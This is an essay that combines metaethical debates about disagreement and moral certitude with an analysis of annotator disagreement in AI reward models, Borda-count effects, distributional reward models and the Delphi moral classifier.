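If one person likes olives and another doesn't, it seems odd to say that they disagree. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, makes the point with an invented sentence, "It is throbby in here", which people may assert whenever they have a headache. Someone without a headache could reply "No, it isn't", but the two would have nothing to disagree about. Expressivists need to explain why two people with opposed attitudes to reading a partner's messages do disagree.

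Two people can have attitudes that can't both be satisfied without disagreeing. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017), in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, point out that two badminton players don't disagree just because each wants to win. People can also disagree when their attitudes don't conflict. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, imagines one person who thinks an act would be morally better than not doing it, and prefers that it happen, and another who thinks the two options morally equal and doesn't mind which happens. The second person would happily let the first have her way, but they clearly disagree about whether the options are equal. Some of the four annotators who tick "not wrong" may be in the second person's position, since they needn't favour snooping.

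Stevenson's own condition, that neither side is content with the other's attitude, doesn't solve the problem. Björnsson argues that it is too weak if each side must only prefer that the other felt differently, and too strong if each must try to change the other's mind. On the stronger reading, annotators who work alone wouldn't count as disagreeing, because they aren't trying to persuade anyone.

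Later expressivists looked for something the two sides have in common. In Blackburn's example, one spouse would allow smoking in their house and the other would forbid it. They disagree because the house can have only one policy. Gibbard compares people's plans for the same circumstances. On his account, badminton opponents don't disagree, because each would also plan to win if she were in the other's place. He argues that different plans for the same circumstances amount to more than a difference in character because people work out how to live by learning from one another. He accepts that with someone whose outlook is hopelessly remote, there might be no point in treating the difference as a disagreement. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer find this hard to believe, because opponents over abortion seem to disagree more deeply as they become more entrenched. Ridge proposed that two people disagree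 if nobody could fully follow the advice both would sincerely give. But someone might think a killing wrong and still not advise against it, because she wants the killer to reach the right decision alone.

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer propose that people disagree when they have different attitudes and a shared project that gives at least one of them a reason to change. If Alice plans to paint a fence green and Bob plans to paint it blue, their shared project gives at least one of them a reason to reconsider. Two badminton players each want to win, but they don't disagree, because playing the game gives neither a reason to stop wanting that. On this theory, annotators who split six to four disagree if they are setting a single policy for a chatbot. If they are only describing their own feelings for a survey, they disagree only if they share some wider project, such as finding a way to live together.

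Dreier tentatively suggests that I disagree with your attitude if I couldn't add it to my own without changing my mind. By this test, someone with a headache doesn't disagree with someone without one, which is right. But the test also seems to imply that people who prefer soup to salad disagree with people who prefer salad to soup. Expressivists can improve on it by adding Blackburn's suggestion that moral attitudes involve demands on other people. Someone who prefers soup asks nothing of people who prefer salad, but someone who condemns snooping demands that nobody do it, including people who see nothing wrong with it.

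Cognitivists seem to have a much simpler explanation, that the two sides hold beliefs that can't both be true, but it works only if both sides use "wrong" for the same property. Björnsson thinks deep moral disagreement is some evidence that they don't, because people with very different ideas of what makes acts wrong may be trying to get different things right. The belief-report model also requires all ten annotators to use "wrong" for the same property, because it gives them all one correct answer.

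### Three readings of six to four

Suppose again that six annotators tick "wrong" for reading a partner's messages and four tick "not wrong". In the belief-report model, errors are still independent and the prior odds are still even, but each annotator is now 80 per cent accurate instead of 60. Each tick of "wrong" multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each tick of "not wrong" divides them by 4. The two extra ticks of "wrong" therefore leave odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent, that the act is wrong and the other four annotators made a mistake.

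The preference model scores condemning the practice ln(6/4), or about 0.41, higher than letting it pass. This is a weak preference for condemning, and it doesn't imply that anyone has made a mistake.

If a annotators tick "wrong", b tick "not wrong" and each has accuracy p, the two results are

log-odds that "wrong" is correct = (a − b) × ln(p / (1 − p))

lead for condemning = ln(a / b)

The first depends on the difference between the two counts and the second on their ratio. If a hundred annotators split sixty to forty, the ratio is the same, but the difference grows from 2 to 20. With 80 per cent accuracy, the odds would be more than a trillion to one. But people that accurate would split this evenly on fewer than one item in 100,000, so the developer should conclude that they are less accurate than she thought. If she re-estimates their accuracy at 60 per cent, the odds are still above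 3,000 to 1.

| "Wrong" to "not wrong" | Accuracy | Odds that "wrong" is correct | Lead for condemning | Share who condemn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 80% | 16 to 1 | 0.41 | 60%, give or take 30 points |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | over 3,000 to 1 | 0.41 | 60%, give or take 10 points |
| 600 to 400 | 60% | about 10³⁵ to 1 | 0.41 | 60%, give or take 3 points |

The belief-report model assumes that one of two answers is correct and treats each label as new evidence about which one it is. Under this model, even a small majority makes one answer almost certain to be correct if there are enough labels, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. The preference model estimates how annotators are divided. More labels narrow the margin of error, shown here at the usual 95 per cent level, but give no reason to expect the division to shrink.

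Both calculations treat the annotators as alike, but perhaps six of the ten firmly oppose snooping and four firmly accept it. Suppose condemning leads by 3 for each of the six, who would then tick "wrong" 95 per cent of the time, and trails by 3 for each of the four, who would tick it 5 per cent of the time. On average, 59 per cent of their ticks would be "wrong", and a single score fitted to all of them would give condemning a lead of 0.37. This is close to the 0.41 above, but a lead that small represents mild disapproval, which none of the ten feels.

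### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's labels but isn't in a reward model's input. One example is which of the two groups an annotator belongs to. Another is which question she was answering, if the developer has mixed answers to several questions.

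They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula handles hidden context by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is, up to rescaling, the average share of people who choose it over each of the other options. In the earlier example, a user wants to read his partner's messages in secret. Reply A explains how, and reply B suggests talking to her. Suppose a third reply, C, declines and lectures him about privacy. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

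| | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reply C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to these figures, scores B about 0.31 above A and so predicts that 58 per cent of annotators will choose B over A, but only 40 per cent do.

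Without the lecture, C, A would have led B by 0.41, as before. Including C therefore changes the winner, even though it is nobody's favourite. This would be reasonable if all hundred annotators were judging the same quality with some random error, because the comparisons with C would be further evidence about how good A and B are. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden variation is independent and identically distributed across the options, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average strength of preference under mild conditions. In the example, the variation comes from two groups with different rankings, and B wins because the developer happened to include C. Someone looking for a compromise might still welcome the result, since nobody ranks B last.

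The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the sixty pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40 per cent and A would win with 60. Their labels comparing B and C would then express neither what they believe nor what they favour.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that asks students whether its chatbot for college applicants should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and poorer students lose advice they rely on. The comparisons record which answer each student prefers but not how much it matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

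Their theorem about the Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to be compared, and a model that can give each option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports the objection that voters choose from a short list, while a chatbot can produce a vast range of related outputs and developers collect new data as the chatbot changes.

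As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a range of scores instead of one. They used Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In one version, the text accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent after training on the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent after training on both. The drop showed that something was missing from the combined data, even though the model had been given no information that annotators were answering two different questions.

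The wider range also helped with prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A model that judged each reply by the low end of its range of scores did so for 13.4 per cent, and was only two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. But a wide range doesn't show why people disagree, since carelessness, a missing fact or a clash of values can each produce one.

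### Finding out why annotators disagree

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the causes of annotator disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes one that separates sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and reports that subjectivity was the main cause in data on offensive language. Missing information leads to what Stevenson called disagreement in belief, and ambiguity can lead annotators to answer different questions. Subjectivity is the cause that cognitivists and expressivists would explain differently. A developer can try to remove the other causes and see how much disagreement is left.

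She can start by supplying missing facts. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) examines a task with no moral content, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and finds that some annotators accept plausible details that the text leaves out while others reject them. Similarly, one person may assume that the partner has something to hide, and another that the partner has asked for privacy.

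Annotators who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much less about which action was preferable, even with the consequences in front of them. Kappa was 0.32 for one set of decisions and 0.36 for another, and pairs of annotators chose the same action 65 to 69 per cent of the time. This resembles Stevenson's example of a dispute about the dole, but three people are a small sample, and a list of consequences may omit facts that matter, such as what someone had promised. A better test would compare the same people's labels before and after they learn the facts.

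Clarifying the terms can remove another kind of disagreement. Tersman mentions that people in two societies may seem to disagree about polygamy when each is judging only the practice in their own society. Written definitions may not be enough to prevent such misunderstandings. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people labelled 150 passages as moralizing or not, using the same instructions. Two student assistants labelled 23 and 24 per cent as moralizing, while three researchers who had worked on the project for longer averaged 38 per cent. The students' figures were probably lower because the project's definition was broader than the everyday one and they hadn't fully absorbed it. If the students and the researchers meant different things by "moralizing", they may not have disagreed about any passage.

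Asking the same question twice helps to show whether individual annotators are wavering or the group is divided. If each of the ten annotators has a 60 per cent chance of ticking "wrong" on each occasion, each will give the same answer twice only 52 per cent of the time. In the example of two firmly opposed groups, the figure is 91 per cent. Repetition also exposes non-attitudes, but it can't distinguish a settled attitude from a settled belief.

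Asking annotators for their reasons gives the most detail. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, which compared human and model judgments, collected verdicts and reasons on 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a set of test questions about morality. The annotators agreed on 88.1 per cent of verdicts (kappa 0.755). For two types of scenario, they could choose from ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The study measured overlap between two people as the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. This overlap averaged 0.420 for everyday wrongs and 0.265 for excuses for not doing one's duty.

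People who agree on a verdict can therefore differ about why it is right, and they may disagree about a new case. Someone who condemns snooping because it is dishonest might accept it if the snooper admits to it, but someone who thinks it disrespectful might not. The low overlap is partly due to the form, though, because many acts are wrong for several reasons and annotators could tick as many or as few as they liked.

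Three leading language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of items. In one item, a driver says he needn't pay a toll because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. This difference was typical of the scenarios about excuses, where the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time.

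Across all the models in the study, the overlap in principles between people and models was 0.350 for everyday wrongs and 0.235 for excuses. The annotators' overlap with one another was only a little higher, so low overlap alone doesn't show that models have a morality alien to ours. The consistent preference for "morally wrong" over "irrelevant" is better evidence of a real difference. But the reasons people and models state may not be what produced their verdicts. The five annotators also all had a broadly Central European background.

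Other studies suggest that much of the disagreement isn't random. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) draws on the philosophical view that there are many values, so a difference in moral judgment can be legitimate rather than an error. It also cites psychologists' finding that people tend to see their own views as objective and their opponents as biased or misinformed, which should make developers hesitate to discard annotators they disagree with. *Learning Moral Diversity* showed that a classifier can learn individual annotators' patterns, but the study had no data on the annotators' politics or moral values, so it could predict disagreement but not explain it.

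Suppose none of these tests changes the split over snooping. A hundred annotators know the same facts, understand "wrong" in the same way and give the same answers a week later. Sixty cite trust, and forty say people are entitled to know whether a partner is cheating. A realist will think that at least one side has a false moral belief, and an expressivist will think that the two sides' attitudes clash. Neither should accept odds of 3,000 to 1 that the sixty are right, because people who rely on the same reason don't provide sixty independent pieces of evidence.

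## How wrong and how sure: what a single score leaves out

The sixty annotators who condemn reading a partner's messages may differ in how wrong they think it is and how sure they are. One may be certain it is wrong but consider it a small fault, like reading someone's postcards. Another may suspect it is a terrible betrayal but be unsure whether it is wrong at all. Both tick "wrong", so a score calculated from the ticks doesn't reflect these differences. Michael Smith based an objection to expressivism on this distinction between how wrong and how sure in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002).

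### Smith's argument

Smith argued that moral judgments vary in three ways. *Certitude* is how confident someone is in the judgment, *importance* is how good or bad they think the thing is, and *robustness* is how well their confidence holds up as they reflect and learn more. Makins (2021) writes in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* that he is as sure that lying is wrong as he is that torturing the innocent is wrong, but he considers torture far worse. Certitude and robustness can also vary independently. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, imagine someone whose strong moral opinions change with the newspaper she happens to read. Someone else may doubt that insects have rights before she has looked into it and doubt it to the same degree after years of study, in which case her certitude is unchanged but more robust.

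Cognitivists can explain this easily. Certitude is how strongly a person believes that an act is wrong to some degree, importance is how wrong she believes it is, and robustness is how stable the belief is. But a desire seems to have only strength and stability. Stability can account for robustness, but strength must then account for both certitude and importance. A moderate desire that people not snoop could therefore be either a confident judgment that snooping is slightly wrong or a hesitant judgment that it is very wrong.

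Expressivists could reply that people are never really unsure about basic moral questions. MacAskill and colleagues don't find this credible, and quasi-realists can't give this reply because they want to keep ordinary moral talk, in which people often express doubt. Beddor's account of "I might be mistaken" also depends on moral uncertainty.

Smith considered one repair that appeals to desires about desires. Certitude would be how strongly you want to have a desire, and importance would be how strong you want that desire to be. He objected that this assignment is arbitrary, since we could just as well reverse it. MacAskill and colleagues add a counterexample. If a demon threatens to harm your family unless you desire to keep your promises, you will want that desire very much, but the threat doesn't make you any surer that you ought to keep your promises.

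### Asking a better version of yourself

Two replies appeared in the same online symposium in January 2003, and both add a belief to the attitude. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, develops Blackburn's idea that wondering whether something is wrong means wondering what an improved version of oneself would feel about it. Certitude is a person's confidence that their improved self would want them to do something, and importance is how much that self would want it. Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would like him to stop smoking, but has no idea whether that self thinks it is time he got married. How much a person actually wants to follow this advice is a separate question, which lets Lenman explain weakness of will. The account remains expressivist because calling that self "improved" expresses approval of it.

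This account provides enough dimensions, but it seems to count confidence about the wrong thing as certitude. Suppose an annotator's improved self is a clever and fully informed version of her. She might be certain that this person would approve of snooping and still wonder whether it is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Lenman can explain doubt about a psychological fact, but not fundamental moral doubt. Lenman's partial answer is that I can also be unsure whether my improved self would endorse my taking his advice, but that is another psychological question. Gibbard's coherent Caligula could be certain that his improved self would endorse himself, but this wouldn't show that Caligula had no room for moral doubt.

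In *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, Ridge (2003) replaced the improved self with an ideal adviser, whose character depends on the speaker's own values. The Muggletonians, for example, a religious sect that distrusted reason and knowledge, would hardly have chosen a fully informed adviser. On this account, my certitude that telling the truth is good is my confidence that the adviser I favour would approve of it. Ridge saw that this leaves out my confidence in my choice of adviser, but doubted that ordinary people have any clear idea of such confidence. His doubt seems too quick, because someone who has always judged acts by their effects on happiness can start to wonder whether happiness is all that matters.

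By 2007 Ridge had accepted that he needed to cover such doubts, and he made certitude depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow her adviser, compared with her other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that when someone falls in love, many of her other desires grow stronger, which makes her desire to follow the adviser relatively weaker. On Ridge's account, she is now less certain of all her moral judgments. Measuring the desire in absolute terms doesn't help, because depression can weaken nearly all of a person's desires without making her doubt that cruelty is wrong. In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) accepts these objections and gives up the proposal.

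### Degrees of being for and degrees of planning

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of expressivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also answer Smith. He uses Schroeder's account, on which thinking that lying is wrong means being for blaming people for lying. Certitude is how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance is how much blame they are for. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people mildly for it. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming people severely for it. According to Makins, Julia Staffel's 2019 reply also builds on being for.

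The structure is right, but Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, doubt that being for behaves like confidence. Depression weakens motivation, so it should also weaken being for, which is a motivating attitude. Being for also responds to considerations unrelated to wrongness. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong and yet not be for blaming murderers, because he thinks blame does more harm than good. People can also be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true, but it is unclear what it would mean for a belief to be stronger than a state of being for something. Schroeder suggests that ordinary beliefs are also states of being for, which would make the comparison possible but give every belief the same problems.

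Certitude also has a maximum, whereas we can always imagine a stronger desire. Sepielli sets the top of the scale by analogy with probability. Everyone is certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong, so everyone must be fully for "blaming or not blaming" it. Bykvist and Olson reply that a person who is almost sure that an act is wrong would then be more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. They compare this to being more in favour of "being happy or not happy" than of being happy, which is absurd. Sepielli could say that being for isn't like ordinary favouring, but he would then have to explain what kind of motivation it is.

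Beddor keeps the two parts but replaces "being for" with planning. Certitude is the degree to which a person plans to blame or resent people who do something, and importance is how severe the planned reaction is. He chooses plans because, like beliefs, they have to be consistent. Nobody can sensibly plan both to spend the afternoon at the library and to stay at home, though she may want to do both. He then needs degrees of planning that obey the laws of probability, and he suggests two ways to get them. One is to treat a plan as a belief about what one will do that also guides one's action. Planning to blame meat eaters to degree 0.8 would then mean being 80 per cent confident, in this action-guiding way, that one will blame them. The other is to treat a plan as a set of dispositions, including those to carry it out, to look for the means and to avoid reconsidering. The degree of the plan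 is then the proportion of relevant situations in which these dispositions take effect.

Beddor comes closest to giving expressivists a certitude that works like probability. But the account shares one of Sepielli's problems, because a utilitarian who is sure that murder is wrong may still plan not to blame murderers. The version with dispositions has another problem, because a disposition to avoid reconsidering sounds more like robustness than certitude. The newspaper reader, for example, is very sure of today's opinion but will readily reconsider it tomorrow.

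### Betting on whether lying is wrong

Ridge now thinks Smith's question was misleading, because certitude needn't be part of the judgment. Many philosophers explain confidence in ordinary claims, very roughly, by the risks a person would take on their truth, and Ridge argues that quasi-realists can say the same about moral claims. Suppose someone believes that if lying is wrong, liars will suffer for it in the afterlife. When she lies, she is betting that lying isn't wrong, and how much she would need to gain to take that bet shows how confident she is that lying is wrong.

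Ridge makes the idea more exact with a choice between $500 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it isn't. If someone has no preference between them and values each extra dollar equally, her confidence p that lying is wrong satisfies 1,000p + 100(1 − p) = 500, so p is about 0.44. The payout doesn't depend on how bad lying is, so the bet measures certitude separately from importance. If the prize were having acted rightly instead of money, the bet might not separate the two, because people would risk more to avoid a grave wrong than a slight one.

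This account avoids the trouble with love and depression better than the others do, and it lets people compare moral with non-moral confidence. Cognitivists share most of its problems. For example, coming to believe there is a prize can change someone's confidence, and James Dreier remarked that neither side can explain what it would be to win a bet on a basic moral claim. Quasi-realists also need to make sense of thoughts beginning "if lying is wrong", so the reply works only if they can solve the Frege–Geach problem, which is a large task but one they already faced.

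### The same problem in choice data

Preference data raises a similar problem. The parallel is an original derivation, not a result from Smith or his critics. It starts from the formula that Thurstone used for his nineteen crimes:

P(A judged worse than B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average seriousness of the two items, and σ is the spread, or standard deviation, of the difference between them from one occasion to the next. If the gap between the averages is 3 and the spread is 3, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. The probability is the same if both are 0.3. From choices on one pair, we can therefore estimate the gap divided by the spread, but not either one separately, however many times the choice is repeated.

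Suppose an annotator compares two replies to each of two requests. In the first, a woman who says she is afraid of her partner asks how to track his phone. Reply A explains how, and reply B declines and suggests a helpline. The annotator usually thinks A is much worse, because tracking someone is a serious matter, but her impression varies widely as she imagines different couples. In the second, a user wants an excuse for missing a party. Reply A offers a white lie, and reply B declines and suggests honesty. She thinks A is very slightly worse, and her impression hardly varies. With the gaps and spreads given above, she calls A worse 84 per cent of the time in both cases. She is equally sure which reply is worse, but her estimate of how much worse is large and vague in the first case and small and precise in the second.

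The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate parameter for spread, so it turns 84 per cent into a lead of about 1.7 for B in both cases. This is a problem for a system that has to weigh how wrong a reply is against other things. Suppose reply A's extra usefulness to the user is worth 1 on the scale of seriousness in each case. On average, explaining how to track the phone is worth 1 − 3 = −2 compared with declining, so the chatbot should decline. Writing the excuse is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the chatbot should write it. A system that used the lead of 1.7 to measure how wrong each reply is would get 1 − 1.7 = −0.7 both times and refuse to write the excuse as well.

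| | Tracking a phone | Excuse for a party |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 3 | 0.3 |
| Spread | 3 | 0.3 |
| A judged worse than B | 84% | 84% |
| Bradley–Terry lead for B | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Average value of choosing A | −2 | 0.7 |
| Chance that A is worse by more than 5 | 25% | almost none |
| Gap after new evidence | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Averages may not be all that matters, since a cautious developer would also consider the one-in-four chance that explaining how to track the phone is worse by more than 5. Harman (2015) uses the name *Uncertaintism* for the view that a person's moral uncertainty affects how she should act, so that even a small chance that a great deal is at stake may count against an act she believes is harmless. Makins lists Harman among the philosophers who reject this view and think people should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe. But a developer who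 doesn't know the true theory still has to choose how the chatbot will answer, and she can't do that sensibly if her data omits how much is at stake.

The table's last row shows what happens when a developer learns more. Suppose a careful review of each case finds that A is better than B by 1, with a spread of 1. The usual way to combine two estimates is to average them, giving each a weight of one divided by the square of its spread. For the phone, the old estimate gets a weight of only 1/9, and the combined gap is (3/9 − 1) / (1/9 + 1) = −0.6, so A is now the better reply. For the excuse, the old estimate gets a weight of about 11, and the gap only falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The same evidence reverses the verdict on the phone but barely affects the one on the excuse, and the developer could not have predicted which would change from the original 84 per cent.

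These calculations treat the spread as uncertainty about how bad something is. That is natural for a cognitivist, but an expressivist can do the same only if moral certitude obeys the laws of probability, which Sepielli and Beddor tried to show. If the spread is just variation in the annotator's mood around a settled attitude, the developer should average it out and needn't treat the matter as uncertain. Choices also don't always reveal doubt. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that A is worse may choose A every time because it is always the likelier answer, and her choices then look the same as those of someone who is certain.

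### Collecting what the score leaves out

The simplest remedy is to ask annotators separately how likely it is that an act is wrong at all and how serious it would be if it were. This would distinguish the two people in the example at the start of this section, one sure of a small fault and the other suspecting a betrayal. The wording needs care, because people may interpret "How confident are you?" in different ways. Ridge notes that in everyday speech it can mean how likely we think a judgment is to withstand further investigation, which is closer to robustness. An annotator who is bored at the end of a shift may also move a slider less far without having become any less sure, just as a depressed person can remain certain that cruelty is wrong.

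In reply to Smith, Makins argues that even simple desires have a feature Smith overlooked, which is how far they conflict. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius badly wants to look at some corpses and is also disgusted by the idea. Makins treats this *ambivalence* as the expressivist's counterpart of moral doubt. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, which put a person like Leontius in the middle along with people who don't care. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately. Developers could also ask annotators about each side separately, since someone who gives a reply 50 out of 100 for harm may be torn or indifferent. But ambivalence isn't always doubt, because someone can be certain that she should break a promise to save a life and still want to keep it.

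Repeating questions gives a direct estimate of how much each person's answers vary. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this variation depends a lot on the task. Few ratings changed in *MM-SCALE*, but in the data Ghafouri and colleagues examined, rewording sometimes changed harm scores by a large amount. The more consistent annotators in that data also gave higher harm scores, so developers shouldn't assume that consistency measures certitude independently of severity. To measure robustness, developers would have to give annotators new facts or a strong opposing argument before asking again.

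A *distributional reward model* gives each reply an average score and a spread, or some other range of scores, instead of a single number. A simple version predicts choices with Thurstone's formula, so comparisons of one pair still can't separate the gap from the spread, but comparisons with other items can help. Suppose the developer knows that another reply, C, is worse than B by 1, and suppose B and C have hardly any spread. In the phone example, the annotator would judge A worse than C 75 per cent of the time, because 3 is well above 1 even with a wide spread. In the party example, the annotator would do so only 1 per cent of the time. A network trained on many overlapping comparisons can learn from such patterns which replies have wide spreads.

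Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the spread is useful in practice by judging each reply by the low end of its range of scores. In pooled data, however, the spread combines each annotator's own doubts with differences between annotators. To separate the two, a developer needs to know who gave each label and to ask the same people more than once.

Comparisons also don't determine the unit of the scale. If we double every average and every spread, the predicted choices stay the same, but the wrongness of helping someone track a phone rises from 3 to 6. To weigh that wrongness against the reply's usefulness, the developer has to fix the unit in some other way, for example by asking annotators how much usefulness they would give up to avoid the harm.

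## Moral classifiers and reward models compared

Comparisons leave the unit of the scale open, and they also don't show where on the scale wrongness begins. A *moral classifier* avoids the second problem because its developers train it on verdicts about single acts, and it returns a verdict instead of a score. The best-known one is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Anyone could type an act into its website and get an answer such as "it's good" or "it's rude". Within a year the public had sent it more than four million queries.

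### Delphi's textbook

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) compiled 1,670,620 examples from five existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank. They trained their model, Delphi, on 1,388,260 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing.

| Source | What annotators had supplied | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb, such as that running the blender at 5am is rude | 1,449,134 |
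| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Choices of the less ethical of two actions | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Judgments of whether social media posts are offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Verdicts on clear-cut everyday scenarios | 20,948 |

People made far fewer judgments than the total suggests. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, which crowdworkers wrote about situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Jiang and colleagues made several examples from each rule by turning it into a question, adding details or changing the grammar. They also reversed rules semi-automatically, so that "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "It is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer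 "No, it is kind". Examples made from these rules account for 87 per cent of the Norm Bank, at about five per rule. Making several examples from each rule is a sensible way to teach a network that wording can vary, but anyone who treated them as independent reports would count each rule about five times.

Most examples are in a *free-form* format, in which Delphi receives an act and returns one of three classes, "good", "discretionary" or "bad", with a short phrase such as "it's irresponsible". "Discretionary" means the choice is up to the individual. In the *yes/no* format, Delphi receives a moral statement and agrees or disagrees. In the *relative* format, it receives two acts and picks the more acceptable one. Jiang and colleagues did not intend people to use Delphi for comparisons, and the website later stopped offering them.

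Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. It had further training on common-sense questions, because seeing what is wrong with asking a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. Jiang and colleagues then trained it for about 72 hours to produce the label for each act. Training of this kind reduces the total of −ln p(j | s) over all the examples, where j is the label for act s and p(j | s) is the probability the network gives to that label. The lower this probability, the larger the penalty.

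### What Delphi got right and wrong

Delphi's reported accuracy was 92.8 per cent. Three crowdworkers rated each sampled answer, and a majority accepted 91.2 per cent of the free-form answers and 94.3 per cent of the yes/no answers. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with thirty. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 without examples.

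These scores are now out of date. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, general-purpose chatbots agreed with the majority of annotators on about 88 per cent of a different set of scenarios. The original comparison was also uneven, because Delphi had been trained on more than a million examples of the same kind as the test. Delphi's detailed results are more informative than its total score. It chose the correct class out of three 80.4 per cent of the time, but merging "good" with "discretionary" raised the figure to 93.5 per cent, so about two-thirds of its errors were confusions between those two. On comparisons it was right 77.8 per cent of the time. It also reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on only a thousandth of the examples, so the rest added about six points.

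Delphi could respond to context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. But its answers also changed for bad reasons. It classed practising the drums as okay at noon and 12.15 but rude at 12.30. It classed torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but torturing it "if others don't see it" as okay. Genocide was also okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* includes an example in which spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Delphi also answered "it's normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean.

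To test Delphi for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3 per cent of them, and 6.1 per cent of those about economic groups such as rich and poor people. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall figure to 0.2 per cent. The original wording is ambiguous, because "have the right" can describe what a country's laws and customs allow as well as make a moral claim. Some of the contradictory outputs may therefore have accurately described an unjust world. Jiang and colleagues also retrained Delphi with corrected answers to 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and religion. The output of the new version, Delphi+, contradicted 0.7 per cent of the original statements.

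### Description or prescription?

Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captures what people think is wrong rather than prescribing what is wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) rejected this in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, within weeks of Delphi's release. A moral judgment is about how things ought to be, so in their view a system that issues moral judgments creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intended. They also argued that Jiang and colleagues were inconsistent about diversity, since a description of moral opinion should include conflicting judgments, but a moral code that included them would contradict itself.

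Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extend the criticism to every system of this type in their published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that, at best, such a system reproduces what a poll of the same people would have found at the time, whereas societies revise their ethics through debate and dissent. They add that many of the judgments aren't moral. For example, Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound health advice.

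In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They answered the point about contradiction by noting that reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgments. They took no side on moral realism, but suggested that a realist could compare pooling moral judgments to averaging many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, while an anti-realist could treat the pooled judgments as a first sketch of the morality that people have constructed.

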